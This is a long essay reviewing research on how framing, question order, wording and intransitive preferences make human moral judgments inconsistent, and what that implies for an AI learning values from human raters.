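Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, responds to philosophers who argue that framing effects discredit moral intuitions. She estimates how many judgments depend on framing by subtracting the percentage who make a judgment under one framing from the percentage who make it under another. One of her examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man who lies to sell a car that may well break down. Participants judged the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88 per cent rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger. When the friend came first, 66 per cent did. Demaree-Cotton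 infers that the order determined 22 per cent of these judgments and left 78 per cent unaffected. Across the experiments in her table, the unaffected share ranges from 60 to 96 per cent and averages 80. She suggests this is good enough for people to trust such intuitions, at least provisionally.

McDonald and colleagues object, correctly, that a difference between groups does not measure the chance that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment. If the same people had judged the car sale in both orders, between 22 and 46 per cent could have changed their answer. Demaree-Cotton's figure of 80 per cent assumes that nobody moves against the general trend, so it is the most favourable reading of the experiments.

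Demaree-Cotton left out of her average the experiments that found no significant effect, which makes judgments look less stable than they are. She also left out the disease problem, because it asks people what they would choose and not what is right. Effects there tend to be large, so omitting it makes judgments look more stable. Most of the experiments in her table varied the order of cases, and only a few varied the wording. Four of those few changed whether the person acting was "you" or a named stranger, and Demaree-Cotton doubts that this difference is morally irrelevant. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a Daily Nous guest post by researchers who ran a larger study, reports that such a change probably makes no difference to either philosophers or laypeople.

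Demaree-Cotton herself raises two further problems with the estimate. First, if frames determine a fifth of judgments, they might sway everyone a fifth of the time or a fifth of people every time. This matters for value learning because a developer could in principle identify a suggestible minority of raters and give their answers less weight, but couldn't do this if everyone were equally suggestible. Second, real situations may contain several frames at once. If each of three frames left 80 per cent of judgments unaffected, and they worked independently, together they would leave only 51 per cent unaffected. At the time, nobody had tested whether frames combine in this way.

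The obvious remedy is to give both versions to the same people, but only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues reviewed did so. The average effect in those was 0.67. This figure can't be compared directly with the effect between groups, because the calculation divides by a different quantity, the spread in how much each person changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect this way and concluded only that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

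People who are tested twice may remember their first answer and try to be consistent with it, which would hide part of the effect. The first answer can also influence the second, which is worth studying in its own right.

### Order, expertise and reflection

People may be easily swayed because they haven't thought about such cases before. If so, a developer could get more consistent judgments by hiring experts or making raters slow down. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether expertise or reflection helps, using 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields.

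Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. One was Switch, in which someone can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated the action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Half of the participants were also told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

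| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second | Size of order effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

People who judged Switch first rated diverting the boxcar as somewhat good on average, while people who had just judged one of the other cases rated it as slightly bad. Judging Switch first had a much weaker effect on the other cases, and did little to make pushing the hiker seem acceptable. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. Only 24 per cent gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45 per cent when it came second. Mihailov (2023) remarks that order can make an action people usually accept seem unacceptable, although nothing relevant about it has changed.

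Philosophers were as susceptible as everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had enough participants to detect even a small advantage for the philosophers as a group, and found none. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally went from 26 to 56 per cent when the order changed. Among the remaining philosophers it went from 42 to 52 per cent. The specialists' larger shift may be chance, but it gives no sign that specializing helps. Having a stable opinion on the subject beforehand, as 40 per cent of the philosophers said they had, didn't help either.

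The same participants also answered versions of the disease problem. When the options described deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when the options described lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. These gaps are nearly as large as the one Tversky and Kahneman found, and the sample was many times bigger than most in the field. This is a reason not to apply the corrected average of 0.22 to this problem.

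People told to reflect took about twice as long, with the median time for the first boxcar case rising from 49 to 98 seconds, and were less likely to rate the two cases equally. But the effects of order and wording stayed about the same size. This suggests that telling raters to think carefully won't be enough. It is weaker evidence about serious reflection, since spending a minute and a half alone with a questionnaire is very different from arguing with colleagues for a week.

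Order may affect people's judgments about general principles less than their verdicts on specific cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers, 59 per cent said yes if they had seen Switch first and 62 per cent if they had seen it second, which is no real difference. But in an earlier experiment of theirs, the order of the cases had changed philosophers' agreement with this principle by 16 percentage points. So it isn't clear that an AI could avoid order effects by asking people about principles instead of cases.

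The study in the Daily Nous post found something similar about expertise. It tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five scenarios. The laypeople showed a bias in four and the philosophers in three, by a lenient statistical standard. The philosophers' three included one that varied whether outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost, and one in which a decoy option affected the choice between the others (menu dependence).

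Some judgments move less than others, though. Judgments about Push hardly shifted, and several other experiments have found no order effect for it. Demaree-Cotton points to research outside ethics in which framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes, for example about abortion. She expects the same of everyday moral convictions, since psychologists mostly test dilemmas they designed to be difficult. If she is right, which is plausible, framing matters least where people are surest. But a learner gains little from asking people about cases on which everyone already agrees, so developers most need human judgments on the hard cases, where wording and order have more influence.

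### Asking in a different way

Researchers can also keep the case the same and change the wording of the question. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) gave people 15 short stories and asked whether the act in each was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy.

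This needn't be an inconsistency. A person can think that a frightened witness was wrong to lie and still not blame her. The problem is treating the answers as interchangeable. *It's not right but it's permitted* observes that psychologists have for years interpreted "appropriate", "right" and "permissible" as synonyms, although the evidence on whether people use them that way is mixed. A developer who merges several datasets of moral judgments could make the same mistake.

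*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports a more troubling result from six studies with 719 participants in total. The studies compared two killings. In one, someone kills a person directly and saves many others. In the other, someone kills a person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, and saves only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they rated each on its own, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they saw the two together.

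A likely explanation is that people find it hard to judge whether a number of people saved is large when they see it alone. When they see the numbers side by side, they can compare them easily and begin to give them more weight than the way the victim dies. Landy and colleagues found the reversal both when different people did the two tasks and when the same people did both, so differences between groups can't explain it.

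Researchers also compared choosing and rating with a third task, called matching, in which people adjust one option until it seems as good or bad as another. People treated the direct killing that saved many as the better option more often when matching than when choosing or rating. Similar preference reversals occur with bets, where people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Susceptibility to the moral reversal correlated with how much people trusted their intuition, as measured by a questionnaire.

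The sample is modest for six studies, although Landy and colleagues registered their plans for five of them in advance. If the result holds up, two developers trying to teach an AI the same raters' values could get conflicting data because one asks the raters to score answers one at a time and the other asks them to compare answers in pairs. The two datasets could rank the same pair of actions in opposite ways even if each is consistent, so neither developer could detect the conflict from their own data.

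Landy and colleagues interpret their findings as evidence that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments in response to the task instead of consulting an existing ranking. If so, a learner may have no ranking to discover. But the results also fit a less radical interpretation. Someone might care steadily about how a victim dies and how many people live, without having a fixed way to weigh one against the other. The task would then affect how much weight each consideration gets, but a learner could still find out what the considerations are.

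### The same question a week later

The simplest test of consistency is to ask people the same question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save others, then asked them again six to eight days later. Only the characters' names changed, to make participants less likely to remember their first answers. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

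The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On average, 49 per cent of ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, reversing the judgment of whether the character should act. The reversal rate varied by dilemma, from 8 per cent for a surgeon who could kill a patient to get organs for five others to 20 per cent for someone who could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one.

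Some of this is surely carelessness, or people with no real opinion clicking near the middle. But the average reversal covered 3.6 points on the seven-point scale, which is large for a careless mistake. Hard dilemmas might also produce unusually unstable answers, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that their correlation did not stand out from those reported earlier for other measures of moral judgment, including agreement with general moral statements. The comparison is rough because the earlier studies used different rating scales and some left longer gaps between rounds.

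People aren't being inconsistent if they change their minds because they have learned something or thought further. To see whether this had happened, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, their new opinions should have lasted, but those who had switched once were more likely than others to switch again. Only 16 per cent of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the rest, because people don't always know why their opinions change.

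Between the first two rounds, 46 per cent of participants never crossed the midpoint, 33 per cent crossed it on one dilemma, and the remaining fifth crossed it on two or more. Most people's overall pattern of answers therefore stayed recognizable, though any single answer was less reliable.

If about one judgment in seven reverses within a week when the wording stays the same, some of the people who switch between frames in framing experiments would have switched anyway. Researchers who test the same people on separate occasions need a comparison group that sees the same version twice, or they will attribute ordinary changes of mind to the framing.

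If a rater's answers vary at random around a settled opinion, a developer can average out most of the variation by repeating the question or asking many similar ones. This doesn't remove the effect of framing, because a given wording tends to push people in the same direction. A thousand more answers to the "lives saved" version of the disease problem would only make a learner more certain of a preference that the other version reverses.

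## Are people's moral preferences intransitive?

Preferences can form a cycle even when the wording of the options stays the same. The classic evidence comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before and had a slightly better chance of winning, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Players saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to pay out.

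Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between the first gamble and the last and take the likelier one. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who showed signs of doing this, and gave each of them every pair 20 times over five weeks. One student chose the bigger prize 75 to 85 per cent of the time in each of the four neighbouring pairs, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 gamble 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

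He selected people who already showed the pattern, so we can't use his experiment to estimate how common cycles are. He only set out to show that he could produce them reliably.

### Cyclic or just changeable?

Even that conclusion is open to doubt. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Her preferences seem to form a cycle, but she always picks the nearer place, and she teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. She has a consistent ranking on each day, but the ranking changes from day to day. This is the Condorcet paradox again, with one person's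 three days in place of three raters.

A better test asks what someone could produce by switching between consistent rankings. Suppose a person chooses X over Y 90 per cent of the time, and Y over Z 90 per cent of the time. If every choice follows some consistent ranking, Y comes above X at most 10 per cent of the time, and Z above Y at most 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining 80 per cent or more, X is above Y and Y is above Z, so X must be above Z. If the person chooses X over Z only 70 per cent of the time, no mixture of consistent rankings can explain it. The general rule, called the triangle inequality, is

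P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. The other pattern gives 1.1 and fails, even though its majorities form a consistent ranking. Tversky's method of looking at majorities can therefore wrongly indicate a cycle or miss a real inconsistency.

His student chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one 70 per cent of the time, the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 one 60 per cent of the time, and the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 per cent of the time. Adding the first two rates and subtracting the third gives 1.15, which is over the limit, but with 20 trials per pair, chance could easily account for the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and the data from more than 20 other studies. They found violations in roughly 5 per cent of tests, about as often as chance would produce them.

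Passing this test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. A person who held the adviser's cycle two days in three, and the reverse cycle on the third, would produce the same figures as hers without ever having a consistent ranking. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts the method with a rival that assumes people's preferences hold steady for a while and repeats each question to estimate how often they slip. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's experiment and found that many individuals again had majority cycles where predicted. But the adviser has a majority cycle too, so this evidence can't settle the dispute by itself.

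### Which patients should be treated?

Most research on cycles concerns choices that people make for themselves. Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, looked for cycles in a moral choice. They asked 82 people in London, nearly three-quarters of them students, which of two groups of patients the National Health Service should treat. All the patients were in their mid-thirties and had recently fallen ill. Without treatment, they would live a normal lifespan at a stated level of health, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Treatment would return them to perfect health. The researchers told participants that gains of equal size on the scale benefited a person equally, wherever on the scale they occurred.

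| Option | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 48 | 27 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Health without treatment | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gain per patient | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Total benefit | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.47 | 2.55 | 2.64 |

From A to E the patients become fewer and sicker, and the total benefit rises slightly. Someone who wants to maximize total benefit or help the worst off should therefore prefer the later option in every pair. Someone who wants to treat as many people as possible should prefer the earlier one.

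Participants answered each of 16 questions three times, in random order. In one question, one group was both larger and sicker than the other, and the researchers excluded three people who chose the wrong group at least twice. They counted each of the remaining 79 participants as preferring whichever option that person chose at least twice. The next table gives the percentage who preferred the row option to the column option.

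| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58.2 | 41.8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| B | | 54.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| C | | | 51.9 | 24.1 |
| D | | | | 38.0 |

Majorities preferred A to B, B to C, and C to D, each time treating more people who were less ill. But when the options were further apart, majorities preferred to treat the sicker group. The majority verdicts contain three cycles:

- A over B, B over C, C over A
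- B over C, C over D, D over B
- A over B, B over C, C over D, D over A

Option E is in none of them, because a majority preferred it to each of the other four.

Consistent people can produce cycles as a group, so the individual results matter more. Of the 79 participants, 47 (59.5 per cent) made no cycle, 28 (35.4 per cent) made cycles of the kind the researchers had predicted, and four (5.1 per cent) made other cycles. If participants had tossed a coin for each of the ten pairs, only about 12 per cent would have avoided a cycle, so they were far more consistent than chance.

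### The similarity rule

The prediction came from a rule of thumb that Voorhoeve and colleagues adapted from research on gambles:

1. If one option is at least as good in both respects and better in one, choose it.
2. Otherwise, if the options look similar in one respect and different in the other, choose the one that is better where they differ.
3. Otherwise, decide in some other way.

Between A and B, the gains of 0.05 and 0.09 look similar but the numbers of patients, 48 and 27, do not, so the rule selects A. It selects B over C for the same reason. Between A and C, the gains of 0.05 and 0.13 may look different enough for the rule to give no answer. People then decide on another basis, which for most participants was concern for the sicker patients, so they choose C and complete the cycle. The rule can also explain why most people preferred E to D. The numbers of patients, 15 and 12, look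 similar too, so people again decide out of concern for the sicker group.

Participants' explanations support this account. When asked to justify their choice between A and B, 40.5 per cent mentioned how close the health gains were, compared with only 2.5 per cent for the choice between A and E. One person who chose A over B wrote that there was "only 0.04 difference in severity of problem".

Other pairs differed sharply in both respects. In one, participants could treat ten patients who would each gain 0.95 or 50 patients who would each gain 0.20. About 86 per cent chose the ten, although treating the 50 would have done slightly more good in total. Of all participants, 49.4 per cent chose the ten and also preferred A to B, while 5.1 per cent made the opposite choice in both pairs. Overall, the similarity rule best described 41.8 per cent of participants and matched 78.5 per cent of their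 choices.

The uneven split between the two directions of cycle doesn't rule out careless slips as the cause. One of the researchers' arguments is that slips should produce cycles in both directions equally often, whereas 28 people cycled in one direction and four in the other. This assumes that people slip equally often on every pair. Suppose someone always wants to treat the sicker group but answers at random when two options are very close. They reliably choose C over A, but choose at random between A and B and between B and C. They will complete the predicted cycle a quarter of the time and never complete the reverse one.

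Regenwetter and colleagues also object to comparing how often a cycle and its reverse occur. The adviser in their example is transitive every day, but if the student asked her about each of the three pairs once, on days picked at random, she would complete her cycle with a probability of 8 in 27 and the reverse cycle with a probability of only 1 in 27.

The written explanations are therefore better evidence than the direction of the cycles. People may have invented their reasons afterwards, but those answering at random would have had no reason to give this particular explanation so often. The results also don't suggest that people were wavering between moral principles. Someone who wanted to treat the most patients at one moment and the sickest at the next would prefer the earlier option equally often in all ten pairs, but the share preferring it fell from 58.2 per cent for A and B to 22.8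 per cent for A and E. Most likely, a sizeable minority really did choose in cycles, on options designed to make them do so. This doesn't settle whether an AI learning people's values should trust such choices.

### Consistent answers about a war

A much larger study found people more consistent. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults about a war that one country is certain to win. That country can fight the enemy's army, which will kill many soldiers on both sides, or bomb enemy cities, which will kill civilians but end the war sooner. It can also do some of each. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and sacrificing 4 million civilians would save them all. Participants chose the option that felt morally right from the two extremes and three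 compromises.

The 21 versions varied the number of soldiers at risk from 2 million to 7 million, and the number of soldiers saved for each civilian killed from 1.17 to 7. Each participant answered all 21 in two contexts. In the basic context, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. The other context changed one of these facts, so that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

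The researchers measured consistency with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which economists apply to shoppers who face changing prices. Here the number of civilians killed to save soldiers takes the place of price. When someone chooses an outcome, the researchers infer that the person finds it at least as right as every other outcome on offer. They also assume that saving more of one group is better if no fewer of the other group are saved. Transitivity then links choices from different versions into chains. A violation occurs when one chain implies that X is at least as right as Y and another implies that Y is more right than X.

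The researchers give an example with three choices, each written as a pair of numbers. The first number is the civilians spared and the second is the soldiers saved, both in millions.

| Soldiers at risk | Outcomes on offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (2, 2) |
| 7 million | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (1, 3) |
| 7 million | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 3), (1, 5), (0, 7) | (0, 7) |

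The first choice implies that (2, 2) is at least as right as (1, 4), which is better than (1, 3) because it saves another million soldiers. The second implies that (1, 3) is at least as right as (0, 7). The third implies that (0, 7) is at least as right as (2, 3), which is better than (2, 2). Together, the three choices imply that (2, 2) would have to be better than itself. The researchers count 15 violations in this cycle, and a participant could make up to 152 in one context.

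Within each context, most people never violated GARP. The share was 71 per cent in the basic context and 77 and 78 per cent in the other two. Simulated participants who answered at random made a median of 61 violations. Another simulated group responded to the numbers of lives at stake as real participants did on average, but otherwise chose at random, and still made a median of 45 violations.

In both contexts, 367 participants chose the same extreme every time, so they passed without having to weigh anything. The participants who sometimes compromised are more informative, because compromises create many opportunities for violations. Between 58 and 64 per cent of them, depending on the context, had no violations.

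The test's result also depends on how researchers describe the outcomes. The test counts lives spared, although participants read about deaths. In terms of deaths, the person in the example twice accepted the loss of 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers. The third time, that outcome wasn't available, and they accepted the loss of 4 million civilians. A single ranking of outcomes by deaths fits all three choices, so a person can violate GARP in terms of lives spared and still be consistent in terms of deaths.

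### How much is a civilian's life worth?

Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula for moral rightness to the average answers in each context. With their estimates, it comes close to

rightness = √(α × civilians spared) + √((1 − α) × soldiers saved)

Here α is the weight on civilians, and 0.5 means both groups count equally. Because of the square roots, each extra life saved in a group adds a little less than the one before, so a compromise can come out best. The weight was 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, 0.61 when neither group was willing, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. If killing one civilian saves two soldiers, the best compromise under the formula saves about 68, 56 and 33 per cent of the soldiers respectively.

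These weights are averages and may not match any one participant, but individuals changed their answers too. About 78 per cent judged differently in their two contexts, and almost half of them had no violations in either context. The researchers infer that people construct a moral ranking for the situation in front of them and replace it when the situation changes.

### The dispute with Greene

The researchers also used their results to criticize the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. In this theory, an emotional alarm against harming an innocent person competes with reasoning about costs and benefits, and the judgment depends on which prevails. Greene and a colleague had suggested that people can't weigh the alarm against other considerations, and had called for this to be tested. If they were right, people should always choose an extreme, but 71 per cent of participants compromised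 in at least one context.

Greene replied in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023), that his theory leaves room for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that he had neither mentioned nor disputed their main point. They argue that even if the theory allows compromises, nothing in it would make a series of them consistent with one another.

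The original paper is right that responding to the numbers is not enough, as the simulations show, but it goes too far in claiming that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises. Consider someone who always picks the middle option or, when two options share the middle, the one that saves more soldiers. That person would never violate GARP in these 21 versions, because no other available option has a higher product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. They choose as if maximizing that product, though they need not have thought about it.

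Few participants can have followed this rule throughout, because those who compromised took an intermediate option only 58 per cent of the times one was available. But the example shows that consistent answers don't prove that a person is consulting a ranking, which matters for any learner that is meant to infer why people choose as they do.

### Why both results can be true

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. In both, most people were consistent, and far more so than if they had answered at random. The studies used different tests, so the 59.5 per cent of people without a cycle in one is not comparable with the 71 per cent without a violation in the other.

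The remaining difference probably depends largely on which options looked similar. In a further group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern Tversky was looking for with his original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the gaps in the chance of winning. Voorhoeve and colleagues chose their health levels so that neighbouring options would look alike. They also showed patients' health before and after treatment without stating the size of the gain, and printed the health figures smaller than the numbers of patients. They acknowledge that such details influenced what looked similar.

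In the war dilemma, neighbouring options differed by at least a million civilians and a million soldiers, and nobody is likely to overlook either difference. Both losses were counted in lives, and the question stated how many soldiers each civilian's death would save. Participants also usually saw a range of options together rather than a single pair. They therefore had little reason to use the similarity rule. If researchers rewrote the dilemma as a series of pairs in which one kind of loss barely changed from one step to the next, cycles might well appear.

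The other part of the explanation is that GARP was applied within one context at a time. Someone can rank outcomes one way when the soldiers are conscripts and another way when they are volunteers, and be consistent within each context. If a researcher combined the two sets of answers without tracking who had volunteered, the same person could appear to contradict themselves. The facts differ between the two contexts, so this would not be a framing effect. A full description of each outcome, which Broome recommends, would include whether the people who died had chosen to fight.

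Choices between patients may work in a similar way on a smaller scale. Comparing A with B draws attention to the number of patients, while comparing A with C draws attention to how ill they are. In the war dilemma, people may have focused on the same thing in all 21 versions, which would have kept their answers consistent. On this view, whether a learner encounters cycles depends heavily on which comparisons it requests. Two drafts from the same chatbot are often alike in most respects, so raters may choose between them based on the one visible difference.

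## Which inconsistencies are mistakes, and which reflect what people value?

About a third of the participants in the patient study chose in cycles, apparently because they neglected a difference that looked small. If that was a mistake, a learner should correct it. But people can also contradict a single ranking because they care about something it leaves out, and correcting those choices would remove part of what they value.

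### The case for error

Voorhoeve and colleagues argue that choices of this kind are a poor guide to anyone's values. In their main example, people prefer treating 48 patients who would each gain 0.05 on the health scale (A) to treating 27 sicker patients who would each gain 0.09 (B). B does slightly more good in total and helps the sicker group, so A is the wrong choice on every standard theory of justice, including those that weigh these two aims against each other.

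That isn't decisive, because philosophers test theories of justice against people's judgments about cases, which they couldn't do if a theory could always overrule a judgment. The same people's other choices are better evidence. Someone who always wants to treat the larger group could defend A, and that rule best fitted the choices of about one participant in eight. But most of those who chose A over B switched to the smaller, sicker group once the difference in health was obvious.

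The reason people gave for choosing A also looks weak. One participant wrote that the two groups differed in severity by only 0.04, but each patient in A would gain only 0.05. If a difference of 0.04 is too small to matter, a gain of 0.05 hardly matters either.

Voorhoeve and colleagues extend their doubts to other research. In one survey of senior Canadian health professionals, a large majority would rather give 500 cancer patients 20 more years of life each than give 10,000 patients one more year, although both options add up to 10,000 years. Some researchers take this as evidence that people want to concentrate benefits on a few. Voorhoeve and colleagues suggest instead that one extra year looks similar to none, so people neglect it. That is possible, but a psychological explanation of a judgment doesn't show that the judgment is wrong, and the case for error is weaker here. Twenty years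 is long enough to raise a child, and someone could prefer the larger benefit for that reason without overlooking anything.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general case for error in the blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible*. Suppose one in a million people who look at the sky think they see an alien spaceship, and one in a billion really do. Only about one report in a thousand is then genuine, so nobody could learn from the reports that the spaceships exist. Moral intuitions are also noisy, varying with the person, the culture and the way someone asks the question, so they would produce plenty of cycles even if the moral truth were transitive. Because most intuitions do fit a ranking, he concludes that any particular cycle is best explained as a mistake.

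A simple model shows how many cycles noise can create. Suppose a woman ranks A above B and B above C, but gives the wrong answer to each question about a pair with probability e, independently of her other answers. She completes a cycle if she errs only on A against C, or if she errs on both of the other pairs but not on that one:

P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

If she errs 10 per cent of the time, she produces a cycle 9 per cent of the time. Her answers to the same question asked twice differ with probability 2e(1 − e), or 18 per cent. Under this model, cycles should be half as common as changed answers. In the study that repeated six dilemmas after a week, 14 per cent of ratings crossed the midpoint. If people's comparisons were equally unstable, noise alone would produce cycles in about 7 per cent of sets of three options.

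Hanson believes that real preference cycles are about as common as we would expect from people's errors, but cites no study. The argument is convincing for cycles that point in no particular direction. It is less convincing when many people show the same cycle, because independent errors would rarely produce that agreement. A shared bias could explain it, but then someone has to identify the bias, as Voorhoeve and colleagues tried to do. Hanson is also thinking of options picked at random, such as charities, foods or films. People rank those fairly consistently, but that is weak evidence about cases that philosophers have chosen because they set values against each other.

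### When the menu or the wording matters

Suppose a guest at a dinner party can take the last apple in the fruit basket or have nothing. She takes nothing, but she would have taken an apple if the basket had held two. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks the usual conditions for consistent choice. But she has an obvious reason, since taking the last apple would leave none for anyone else. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

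Good manners can produce a cycle in someone's choices. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example of Sen's in which a host offers a guest two items for dessert and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. Offered both apples, the guest politely takes the small one. A learner that recorded only the fruit would find a cycle. If it removed the cycle by reversing the choice between the orange and the small apple, it would get the guest's taste in fruit wrong and miss the politeness.

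The obvious answer to Sen is that these people's preferences are coherent and the record of their choices is incomplete. The first guest would rather take an apple than nothing if that leaves some for others, but would rather take nothing than the last apple. This is right about the guest, but anyone who gives this answer concedes Sen's main point, because they have to know about the guest's manners to describe the choice more fully.

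A menu can also convey information. In a classic example, a customer orders chicken when a restaurant offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when frog's legs are on the menu too. The customer may reasonably think that a kitchen able to prepare frog's legs can also cook a good steak.

The wording of a question can do the same. A surgeon who favours an operation is more likely to say that 90 per cent of patients survive it than that 10 per cent die. The two statements describe the same odds, but a patient who is more willing to agree after hearing the first may have correctly inferred that the surgeon recommends the operation. If so, the patient's judgment changed in response to evidence.

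This defence is limited because experimenters usually assign the wording at random, so it carries no recommendation, although participants may not realize this. One way to check whether they inferred a recommendation is to tell them that a coin toss decided which version they read. Anyone who was only responding to a hint should then give the same answer to both versions. If the difference remains, inferred information doesn't explain it, at least for that question.

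### Can "better than" run in a circle?

The guest's apparent cycle disappears once the description includes the manners. Some philosophers argue that other cycles are genuine and that the judgments in them may still be correct. Stuart Rachels devised the first argument of this kind in 1993. It uses a long series of options in which each looks worse than the one before, but the last looks better than the first.

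Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, gives a version with 26 lives, A to Z, which are equally long and similar apart from their pain. Life A contains one year of excruciating agony. In each later life the pain is slightly less intense than in the one before but lasts twice as long, until Z contains 2²⁵ years of something like a hangnail. Nebel doesn't quantify the intensity, but suppose it starts at 100 and falls by about 17 per cent at each step.

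| Life | Years of pain | Intensity | Intensity × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 83.2 | 166 |
| C | 4 | 69.2 | 277 |
| D | 8 | 57.5 | 460 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Y | 16,777,216 | 1.2 | about 20 million |
| Z | 33,554,432 | 1 | about 34 million |

Most people would rather have A than B, because a small relief isn't worth a second year of pain that is almost as bad. For the same reason they would rather have B than C, and so on down to Z. If "better than" is transitive, A must be better than Z. But many people are sure that a hangnail (Z), however long it lasts, is better than a year of agony (A).

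*Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014) describes how audiences react to a similar series. Temkin asks whether they would choose a pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He then asks them to choose between two very long lives, one with 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, later forgotten, and the other with 16 bites a month and no torture. At a lecture to about 40 people, everyone chose the shorter pain, and all but one chose the life with the extra mosquito bite. Temkin estimates that well over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked gave these answers. Random slips could hardly produce that much agreement, although this wasn't a controlled experiment.

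Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the series might never arrive at a mild pain. If each reduction has to be smaller than the one before, the intensity could go from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33 to 1.25 and so on, and never reach 1. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, answers that the reductions can all be the same size, which is no less plausible and reaches a mild pain in a finite number of steps. People can probably tell only a finite number of intensities apart.

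Temkin explains the cycle by arguing that different considerations matter in different comparisons. When we compare neighbouring lives, it seems right to multiply the pain's intensity by its duration. When we compare the first life with the last, it seems right to ask whether the pain would seriously damage a person's life, and the agony is far worse by that standard. If the goodness of each life depended only on what the life contains, each life would have its own score and cycles would be impossible. But if the importance of a consideration depends on which lives we are comparing, there is no reason to expect our judgments to form a consistent ranking.

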